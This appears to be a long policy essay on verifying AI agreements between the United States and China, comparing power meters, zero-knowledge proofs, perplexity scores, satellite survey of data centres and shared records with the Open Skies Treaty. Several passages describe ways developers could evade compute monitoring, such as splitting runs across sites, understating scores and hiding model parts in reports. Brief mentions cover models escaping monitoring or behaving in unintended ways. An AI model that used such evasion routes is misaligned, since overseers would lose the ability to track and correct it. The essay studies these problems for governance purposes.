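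Baker and colleagues consider a more intrusive version, in which devices vetted by both sides would intercept the data that chips send to one another. These taps could observe training directly. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. The taps would also handle some of a laboratory's most sensitive data, so the analysis would have to run on a small group of computers that both sides could physically guard. Researchers don't yet know how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

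### Meters

For AI, the closest equivalent to a deliberately low-resolution camera is a power meter. It shows how heavily the chips are being used but doesn't reveal the model itself.

Suppose each chip in a data centre sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. A site with 40,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-days available in the same period. Its owner declares 2 million chip-days of work, but meter readings suggest that the chips were busy for 3.4 million. The missing 1.4 million would be enough for an undeclared run of about 5 × 10^25 operations. The meters can't show whether the gap comes from a secret model or a badly kept log, but the observer can ask the owner to explain it.

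To convert electricity use into chip-days, the observer has to know how much power a given kind of work should draw. Baker and colleagues treat this as an open research problem, along with designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof cases for the servers. They would combine the meters with spot checks, in which trusted computers repeat parts of a declared run to see whether it happened as described. Those checks need the code and data, so they reintroduce the risk of exposing secrets that metering avoids.

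Hourly meter readings show whether the chips are busy, but readings taken many times a second might also reveal the pattern of a training run and something about its design. An agreement could set a minimum interval between readings, as Open Skies limited the ground resolution of its cameras, and both sides could test the meter before installation. This is probably the closest available copy of the camera rule. Like that rule, though, it would limit only one property, and better analysis might one day extract more from hourly readings than anyone expects.

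### Proofs that answer only yes or no

A zero-knowledge proof is a more elegant way to separate evidence from secrets. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could, in principle, prove that its records show a run of fewer than 10^26 operations without disclosing the exact number or the program.

Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. He does not think this settles how much a whole monitoring system would leak when facing a hostile state. Under stated assumptions, a proof of this type limits what its own messages reveal. It can't establish that the records were accurate, so it would still need a trustworthy chip or meter.

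The questions need limits as well. If an observer could ask whether a run was above or below any size it chose, it could pick the midpoint of the remaining range each time, and ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the run's size to about one thousandth of the original range. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, much as the members of Open Skies agreed on the permitted altitude before a flight. Of the instruments discussed here, this one seems likely to leak the least information, but it has been tried only on small, controlled tasks.

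### A single number for progress

OpenAI has suggested measuring the models rather than the chips. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores on a measure called perplexity and proposed using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

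Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model reads a sentence it has never seen and gives the next two correct words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms, (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words.

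overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

At first sight, this instrument suits rivals very well, because they can learn from the score roughly how far a developer has got but almost nothing about how it got there. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. In an agreement to prevent surprise, each government would want that clearer picture of the other side.

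However, the scores are hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. A model that reads "unpredictable" as one piece faces a different task from a model that reads it as three. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could solve this fairly easily with a common set of test data. If the parties were rival governments, someone would also have to keep the test data out of both sides' training data.

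Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, raised more serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The measure doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its score look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning,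 which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A foreign government that followed only this number would have concluded that the company had made little progress, even though its models were learning to reason through difficult problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability rose about half as fast at the same perplexity as it did at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. The result may not hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a rival watching perplexity would miss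 roughly half of the progress.

The objection about reinforcement learning applies mainly to a cap. Countries that only reported their scores to each other would have no cap to work around, so reporting should not distort research very much. The objection that scores could mislead is harder to dismiss, because a country that wanted to surprise its rival would have good reason to appear further behind than it was.

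Larsen and colleagues would address this by giving technical auditors access to the pretraining methods and data. They support OpenAI's proposal despite its flaws, since they think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating and the standard could improve over time. That may be enough for companies in one country that share a regulator. For the United States and China, it raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again. The score is easy to share, but checking it properly means showing somebody the methods that produced it, which are the secrets each side most wants to keep. Larsen and colleagues also observe that the proposal names nobody to judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

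### Measuring the work instead

Kaplan's remedy, according to 凤凰网, is to track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

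Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of three such figures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing to make models more capable, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for other research.

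Percentages like these are useful because they are coarse. If the share going to capability research jumped from 64 to 85 per cent, a rival would have reason to suspect a sprint but would learn nothing about the methods. It would still learn something about the company's strategy, and could combine the figures with a count of chips to work out the size of the company's research effort. The categories also require judgement, because no meter can distinguish safety research from capability research and the same experiment may serve both. An auditor would therefore have to look at the projects themselves.

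Companies could start publishing these figures now, as Anthropic has. But an outside evaluator invited by an American company is very different from one the Chinese government would accept as a witness. The invited evaluator has no equivalent of the bar target, which produced the same result no matter who read it.

### Testing the instruments together

Daley suggests that governments, laboratories and chip makers jointly test the candidate instruments before anyone drafts a treaty, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises, to learn what each instrument detects and what other information it reveals. He points to an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Governments later built these methods into the treaty that bans all nuclear tests.

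Members of Open Skies also had years to practice, because Russia took nine years to ratify the treaty. In the decade before it came into force, members made more than 400 trial flights, and Germany hosted two practice certifications with five foreign aircraft at each. Spitzer credits this experience with the smooth certification of aircraft from ten countries once the practice was over.

The members of Open Skies took eight years, from 2006 to 2014, to get from the first serious work on digital cameras to the first digital flight. That would be too slow for AI, because a data centre would have replaced its chips at least once and probably twice in that time. The members' power to approve new equipment without another round of ratification would be well worth copying, but in an agreement between two countries each side would still have a veto. American agencies hesitated for eight months over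 a Russian camera made from consumer parts, and they would find a Chinese monitoring device wired into an American data centre much harder to approve.

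## What observation can reveal in time

Daley proposes joint tests of monitoring instruments to learn what each one detects and how quickly it provides warning. Inspectors have, in his words, "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished it and copied the model.

An observation scheme can provide a warning only under three conditions. The dangerous activity must leave a sign that observers can see. Observers must see that sign much more often when there is danger than when there isn't. And the sign must appear early enough to leave time for a response.

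Observation gives useful warning only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose an army needs 30 days to assemble for an attack, and its tanks begin to gather near the border on day 10. If the neighbouring state takes five days to photograph them and three more to agree on what the pictures mean, it has 12 days left. That is enough if it can call up its reserves in 10 days, but not if it needs three weeks.

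Gathering tanks are a useful warning only if they are much more common before attacks than in peacetime. Suppose the neighbour initially puts the chance of an attack this month at 5 per cent. Tanks would gather before 90 per cent of attacks, but they also gather for exercises in 10 per cent of peaceful months. Once the neighbour sees tanks, the chance of an attack rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. If the army holds exercises in 30 per cent of peaceful months, the same photograph raises the chance to only about 14 per cent. An army that exercises constantly can therefore prepare for an attack without photographs of its tanks giving much warning.

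### Tanks, airfields and slow change

Open Skies did well at making military activity visible. *News from Open Skies* (Spitzer 2009) reports that in good weather, black-and-white pictures at the treaty's resolution let analysts identify aircraft, missile sites, ships and headquarters precisely, and artillery, vehicles and rockets by general type. A single flight could cover more than 50 sites, the number Russia had to open to ground inspectors each year under the treaty on conventional forces.

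But only an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of the weapons limited by that treaty stood in the open. Observers in the air could find undeclared equipment, while inspectors on the ground could count what was under a roof at the declared sites. Observers could also measure a storage building from the air to work out how many tanks it could hold, but they couldn't tell whether it held any.

The treaty's notice requirements ruled out short-term tactical reconnaissance, but its flights could reveal the slower changes that its designers had in mind. If a garrison had 30 tanks outside in March, 35 in June and 80 in September, along with a new row of sheds, observers could tell that something was happening and had time to ask about it.

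States used the flights in crises. In 1999 a Russian crew flew over American air bases in Germany while the United States was building up forces for the war in Kosovo. In early April 2008 Canada, France and Italy made a joint flight over Georgia, during what Spitzer describes as the build-up of Georgian forces for that year's war with Russia. Russia bought copies of the film, the only pictures it had bought from other states by early 2009. The war began in August, so at least four governments could have studied photographs of Georgia about four months beforehand. If the pictures showed the build-up, those governments had plenty of time to respond, but the war still happened. The sale also meant that Russia could use the same pictures to prepare for the war.

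### The flights of 2014

The treaty faced its hardest test in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea in March and fighting broke out in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in April. Between April and July, Western states made about twenty flights over Russian territory along the Ukrainian border, according to Spitzer. They could not observe the fighting itself, because unarmed Open Skies aircraft could not enter a war zone. In May Russia offered to let Western states photograph Crimea as part of their missions over Russia, but they refused because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

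Spitzer cites the flights as an example of the treaty's use in a crisis and gives their number and dates. Their findings have to be inferred from what the cameras could do. The pictures would have shown vehicles, aircraft and field camps in the open on the Russian side, and comparing pictures from twenty flights would have shown whether their numbers were growing. The pictures could not have shown what orders had been given, or whether the men in a lorry were volunteers or serving soldiers. Much of the dispute was about those questions, because Russia denied sending troops.

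The flights began after Russia had taken Crimea, too late to warn anyone about that. They might have given warning of a larger invasion in the summer, and perhaps they made some governments less nervous. They did not stop the war in eastern Ukraine, which was still going on when Spitzer wrote four years later.

Calling this a failure of observation would be unfair, because a warning only helps if somebody is willing and able to respond, and Western governments had other evidence that Russia was involved. Russia did keep accepting the flights during the crisis, which many people would not have expected.

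### Finding a data centre from above

A large AI data centre is at least as visible as an air base. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public database of these sites. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start with news reports, company statements and local rumours, then search satellite pictures for cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

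Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To count the fans on the cooling units, the researchers need pixels of 30 cm or less, which happens to be the limit for Open Skies cameras. The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and something has to remove it. The researchers estimate the power available to the computers with a simple formula:

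computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. The true cooling capacity could in principle be half or twice what the model predicts, but Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. If the estimate were 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with known sites, so it may be somewhat less accurate for unfamiliar ones.

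The method can also fail badly. When the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. A nervous government might have accepted the figure. The method can also underestimate a site, because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

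The bigger gap is in coverage. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database may lack many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, since they can direct their own satellites. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite pictures, for a model that it sells to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

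American sites are the easiest to study. Developers need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often put the applications online, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. For one site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of the power used by each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Rules on publishing permits vary widely between countries, and in China even the substation is often indoors. These differences partly preserve the imbalance of 1955, when anyone could photograph America from a hired aeroplane.

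### How much notice construction gives

Construction does give early notice of a new data center. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an observer who sees construction begin may have more than a year to prepare for what the site will be able to do.

The best-studied Chinese example is a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its computer power at 170 MW. The researchers expect its capacity to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. They also mention an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

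Chip supply gives a different kind of evidence, because it limits what a country could be hiding. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing output will be roughly a hundred times Huawei's. If Huawei secretly bought ten times its domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory, but its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An American official could conclude that China will not have a vast hidden fleet of home-made chips in 2028. The estimate does not cover Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

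All this is evidence about capacity. A training run takes much less time than a construction project and is often smaller than people imagine. The table uses the chip speed from the power-meter example, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100-equivalent, and assumes that a site needs as much power for its computing as Horinger does.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Power needed | Time if all of Horinger worked on it |
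|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 7 MW | 4 days |
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 67 MW | 36 days |
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 670 MW | about a year |

By this rough calculation, a developer could do a run of 10^26 operations in a building below 100 MW, and Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites of that size. More efficient chips would need even less power. Satellite images would give observers good notice of a site built for runs of 10^27. For the smaller runs, observers would need to know what was happening inside data centres they had already found and some they hadn't.

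Observers also cannot tell from a building's roof who is using the chips inside. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger firms, and the arrangement for any given site is often secret. Researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones to see whether a site has started work, but the chips in a warm building could be training a new model or answering customers' questions.

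Construction is also a rather poor indicator of danger. Tanks gather at a border for only a few reasons, and attack is one of them. Companies build data centres because customers want AI, whether or not a government is planning a secret sprint. If an observer is equally likely to see new data centres in both cases, the arithmetic used for the tanks implies that seeing them shouldn't change the observer's estimate of the chance of a sprint. An unannounced site with no known customers would be much stronger evidence.

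### Why computing is an imperfect sign

Compute became the standard thing to monitor because more compute has generally produced better models, and because nobody can train a frontier model without a lot of it. Recent disclosures have weakened the first reason and raised questions about the second.

Most of Anthropic's recent models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, who disclosed the figure in December 2026, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates had typically been too high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, commenting the same day, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

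The outside estimates were wrong by a meaningful amount. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov wrote in a reply to backslashN that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. After the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov follows these questions closely, and he was studying a company that operates in an open society, publishes prices and announces its data centres. A foreign analyst studying a secretive laboratory would probably do worse.

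Overestimating the computation needed to train a frontier model is more dangerous than underestimating it for a scheme meant to give warning. If officials believe that training takes 3 × 10^26 operations when it takes 10^26, they will watch for runs three times too large and may ignore one that could produce such a model.

Better algorithms cause this problem by reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. Nesov thinks that methods new in 2026 may cut it to about a third. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26. Two more improvements of the same size would bring it down to about 10^25, which is a 7 MW job in the table above and far below a reporting threshold of 10^26.

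Regulators can lower the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that he said an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation only because the threshold was higher. Anthropic expects the change to affect its own models more than most companies' because it considers its training more efficient. But a run of 10^25 needs a tenth as many chips as a run of 10^26 over the same period, so each cut makes the runs harder to find and adds more ordinary ones to the list.

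Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical scores for predicting text. On Anthropic's internal scale of general capability they scored 130, 133 and 140, a difference that came largely from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes the computing used for reinforcement learning, but an observer who logged only the main training run would have missed most of the change.

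Daley also points out that a finished model can gain new abilities by working on a problem for longer, without another training run. For example, a laboratory that has properly declared its model could give it 10,000 chips for a week to look for flaws in a rival's software. The rival would have received notice of the training months earlier, but an outside observer could not distinguish the dangerous week from any other busy week.

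Finally, a developer can spread one run across several places. If three companies in two countries each contribute 5 × 10^25 operations to the same model, the total is 1.5 × 10^26, but no company exceeds a threshold of 10^26. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because inspectors might see every part of the run and still not know that the parts belong together. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which might expose them, though customers routinely move large amounts of data between data centres.

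Daley still defends compute as a sign for the near term because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished. Nesov similarly argues that even if a model as strong as Anthropic's best now needs only a third as much computing, that may still mean 10^26 operations, so the most dangerous capabilities could still require a lot of it for a while. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But someone replying to backslashN concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause relying on chip monitoring could not last as long.

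Testing what models can do, the obvious alternative, is getting harder as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The tests used public models, but a rival government would care more about unreleased ones.

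### A surprise in October 2026

A recent mathematical discovery is a useful test because its developers published the date and some details of how it happened. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Trying every possibility takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a million billion for 50 variables.

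Faster methods existed, but most computer scientists believed that the time needed in the worst case would always grow exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) briefly explains this belief, known as the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used to argue that many other problems were hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later.

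According to the statement accompanying Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October. The model produced 14 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and had no human input. The public learned of the breakthrough ten days later. Nobody was running an observation scheme at the time, so the answers below about what different observers could have known before the public did are inferences from the published dates and figures.

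**An outside observer** would have learned nothing useful from satellites, because the buildings and their power supply would have looked the same on 16 October as on the 15th. The observer would have learned more from the news. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 8 September that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The company had started work on it only a week earlier. On 7 October, Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) described 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model.

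Anyone reading these stories could have predicted that more famous problems would soon be solved. They had at least nine days to prepare, or more than a month if they took the September announcement seriously. But they had no particular reason to expect 3-SAT, and the announcements were about OpenAI. To foresee Anthropic's result, they would also have had to guess that its private models were about as good. Readers had this warning about a general level of ability because a company chose to publicise its success, whereas a developer with something to hide would have kept quiet.

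**A site inspector** with full access to the meters and the list of chips would probably not have noticed the discovery. Suppose the model uses a trillion of its internal numbers for each token and performs two operations with each number. Fourteen million tokens then take 2.8 × 10^19 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 3.6 million times as many. A single chip at the rate assumed in the table could process the tokens in about 19 hours. Chips are less efficient when they generate text than when they train a model, but even at a tenth of the speed, one chip would finish in about eight days. Anthropic's figure may leave out failed attempts and work on other problems, which could have used far more operations.

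The inspector could have noticed the model's training weeks or months earlier, if the run was large and somebody had declared it. That would have shown that Anthropic was about to have a stronger model, but not what the model would discover.

Rules based on the amount of computing have the same blind spot. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to decide which uses of computing count as making AI more capable. They treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is sensible for their purpose of slowing the whole field, because a company can't do much research on one chip, but it is riskier for preventing surprise. If a model can overturn a central belief of computer science with 14 million tokens, it might find a much better way to train AI, or a way into a rival's network, with a similar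 number.

**A reader of research logs** would have had the best chance, depending on what the logs recorded. Larsen and Dean want companies to record each job's type, the person who started it, the model, the data and the chip-hours used. The first job in their sample record is a training run that takes 96,000 chip-hours. In such a record, the 3-SAT discovery would be a line or two, among thousands of similar lines, showing that an internal model had produced a modest amount of text. The record would still have been useful, because the reader could have learned that the company had an unreleased model and was using it heavily.

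Only someone reading what the model wrote could have known about the algorithm. If the model produced 100 tokens a second in a single stream, 14 million tokens would have taken about 39 hours, and several copies working in parallel would have finished sooner. Someone reading the output as it appeared would have had perhaps a day or two of notice that the model was making progress, provided they could recognise a correct idea in the middle of a very long argument. After 16 October, the same reader would have been up to ten days ahead of the public. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in come closest to this position because they would have access like that of its own risk staff, though their job is to check safety rather than to warn foreign governments.

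The warning turned out to be unnecessary. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that large. If the algorithm had been fast on ordinary puzzles, it could have threatened much of the world's encryption, and ten days would have been very little time to replace it.

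In this case the evidence and the secret were the same text, so no instrument could have separated them. A foreign official who read enough of it to give a warning would also have learned the algorithm. No American or Chinese company would accept such a reader from the other country.

A developer could give a weaker warning, without revealing the method, by telling a rival government that an internal model had just done something it could not do before. OpenAI's announcements in September and October had roughly this effect, although the company made them for other reasons. A private notice would have to arrive before the developer used the new ability, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe the notice.

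Governments with strong laboratories can also learn from their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the hypothesis independently and at about the same time. If rivals are that close, each can learn something about what the other will soon be able to do by trying its own models on the same problems. A country whose models are a year behind would have to rely on what others chose to tell it.

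## Joint crews, shared images and a common record

Members of the Open Skies Treaty shared what they learned about each other, which governments usually keep to themselves. Staff from the observing and the observed country took and processed each photograph together, both governments kept a copy, and any other member could buy one. A country that is behind in AI has an interest in a similar shared record, because it would otherwise have to rely on what its rivals chose to announce. The leading developers worry that others could use such a record to copy their work.

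### Two crews and one set of pictures

On flights over Russia, Russian inspectors sat in the same cabin as the foreign camera operators. The aircraft Germany bought for these flights has four workstations for camera operators and 16 seats for inspectors from the observed country and staff from partner countries, according to Spitzer. The inspectors checked that the crew kept to the certified altitudes.

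After a flight with digital cameras, the two sides sealed the storage devices and took them to a processing station. While experts from both countries watched, technicians turned the raw data into finished images, copied them and checked the copies. They then erased the raw data and confirmed it was gone, so neither side kept a private version.

The observed country therefore knew exactly what its rival had seen, which targets of spying almost never know. Dunay and colleagues contrast this with reconnaissance satellites, whose owners have a monopoly on the information. Sharing also revealed a little about the observers, since a host could study its copies and work out what interested them.

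### Pictures that a government could use in an argument

Suppose Poland counts 80 military lorries at a depot in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on its northern border, and Moscow says there are 30. If Poland's evidence comes from an ally's spy satellite, Moscow can say the picture is old or altered. Poland may be unable to answer, because the ally won't release a picture that gives away how good its satellite is. If the evidence is an Open Skies picture, Russian officers watched the crew take it and Moscow has the same picture on file. Moscow could still argue the lorries had come in for repair, but it would find it very hard to call the picture a fake.

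According to Spitzer, commercial satellite operators concede that their pictures can't match this degree of authenticity, because each company processes its own data with secret methods.

Members could share the images with one another but treated them as confidential. A government could not publish them, and generally could not even give them to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which every member belonged.

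Sharing mattered most to countries without their own satellites, such as the Baltic states, Finland and Poland. One flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites. Germany rented Sweden's aircraft for about 50,000 euros a flight, or 1,000 to 1,700 euros a site, excluding the cost of its own staff. A high-resolution satellite picture ordered at short notice could cost several thousand dollars. A poor country could also join another country's flight, as Ukraine did over Russia from 2015, or buy the pictures.

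### Ten years of rehearsal

Before the treaty came into force, its members flew about 350 trial missions among themselves and another 42 that included outsiders such as Finland and Slovenia, according to Dunay and colleagues. Spitzer gives a similar total. Germany took part in 38 per cent of the flights. The 64 flights in 1999 equalled 39 per cent of the quotas that the treaty would initially have allowed.

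The trial rules were looser than the treaty's. Hosts could close some of their airspace, and the countries on a flight shared the pictures only with each other. Even so, some flights covered great distances, and one Russian crew flew from Washington to Alaska and the Aleutian Islands.

The flights brought together people from many countries. In autumn 1992, aircraft from Denmark, Russia and Canada tested three very different radars over targets in Hungary, and the results helped the Consultative Commission write its rules for radar. In August 2000, 250 people from 31 countries attended an exercise near Munich. Members also used the method in Bosnia after its civil war. Hungary and Romania flew the first mission there in June 1997, with observers from eight other countries, and a joint Russian and American mission followed in November.

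In one routine from the practice certifications, ten inspectors from different countries each looked at the film of a target and identified the narrowest pair of bars they could make out. The organisers combined their judgements into a shared result by discarding the highest and lowest answers and averaging the other eight. A single inspector who had poor eyesight, or who wanted to fail a rival's camera, could not change the result much.

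It is harder to show that any of this made governments trust each other. Russia took part more often after 1996, as one would expect if familiarity built confidence, but the countries that flew together most may already have been on good terms. Dunay and colleagues argue that arms control requires some confidence to begin with, and admit that nobody knows much about how confidence building works.

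The Russian case is not encouraging either. Years of trial flights did not remove the Russian military's fear of espionage, and a quarrel between President Yeltsin and parliament delayed ratification further. Spitzer reports that Russia eventually ratified the treaty because it had come to see it as a cheap way to get information. In 2019, after 17 years of official flights, Spitzer still described relations between Russia's military and many of the other militaries as mistrustful and antagonistic, though the people who worked on the flights found the cooperation inspiring.

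The evidence better supports the smaller claim that working together gave the members confidence in the images, as the smooth certifications after the trial period suggest. That confidence is valuable even if the governments still dislike each other.

### Who would keep a record of AI development?

If the United States and China agreed to record every large training run, they would have to decide who could read the record. For each run, it would list the date, the location, the computing power used, the results of safety tests and anything that went wrong.

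If only the two governments could read the common record, few people could leak it. But a sudden advance could also endanger other countries, and they would have to believe whichever government they liked better. A joint body, such as the secretariat in Daley's proposal, could keep the details and tell each government only when it found an inconsistency. Both governments would then have to trust its staff.

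Sharing the record with every member, as Open Skies did, would give smaller countries evidence they couldn't collect themselves, but it would also make a leak more likely. If each government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the record in a given year, the chance that at least one of two governments leaks it is about 4 per cent. With 34 governments, the number in Open Skies, the chance is 1 − 0.98^34, or about 50 per cent. Open Skies members could accept that risk because a leaked picture of a tank depot does limited harm, whereas a leaked training method could do much more.

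The remaining possibility is to publish the record. There would then be nothing left in it to leak, and far more people would be looking for signs of cheating.

### The AI Futures Project's three versions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the most detailed proposal for a public record in the transparency plan that accompanies its 2026 scenario, AI 2040. The scenario recommends "Plan A", under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would find an estimated 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each could send auditors to the other's sites to check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. These auditors are probably the closest equivalent to an Open Skies crew in any AI proposal.

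The transparency plan covers how much outsiders should learn about the research at those sites. Three versions allow research to continue. A fourth would ban AI research that needs a lot of computing, so there would be no new methods to leak.

Under **total research transparency**, the option the group prefers, almost everything would be public. Companies would still own and run the data centres, but a log of their code, experiments and written model reasoning would go into a database that anyone could ask to see. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the data centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models. Model weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings would go into a second database that no human could open, not even the company's own researchers.

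Under **filtered transparency**, the researchers and their computers would be behind a guarded boundary, with American and Chinese auditors inside. The researchers could go home, and finished models could be sent to the data centres that serve customers. Reports could also be sent out after both sides had approved and redacted them.

Under **algorithmic security**, the researchers and auditors would stay inside and could not send information out, so the governments outside would have to take the auditors' word for almost everything. Even a harmless-looking report could be dangerous, because somebody might hide part of a model in it.

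### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It calls these very rough guesses. It says that its members are not security experts and that it would like security experts to make their own estimates.

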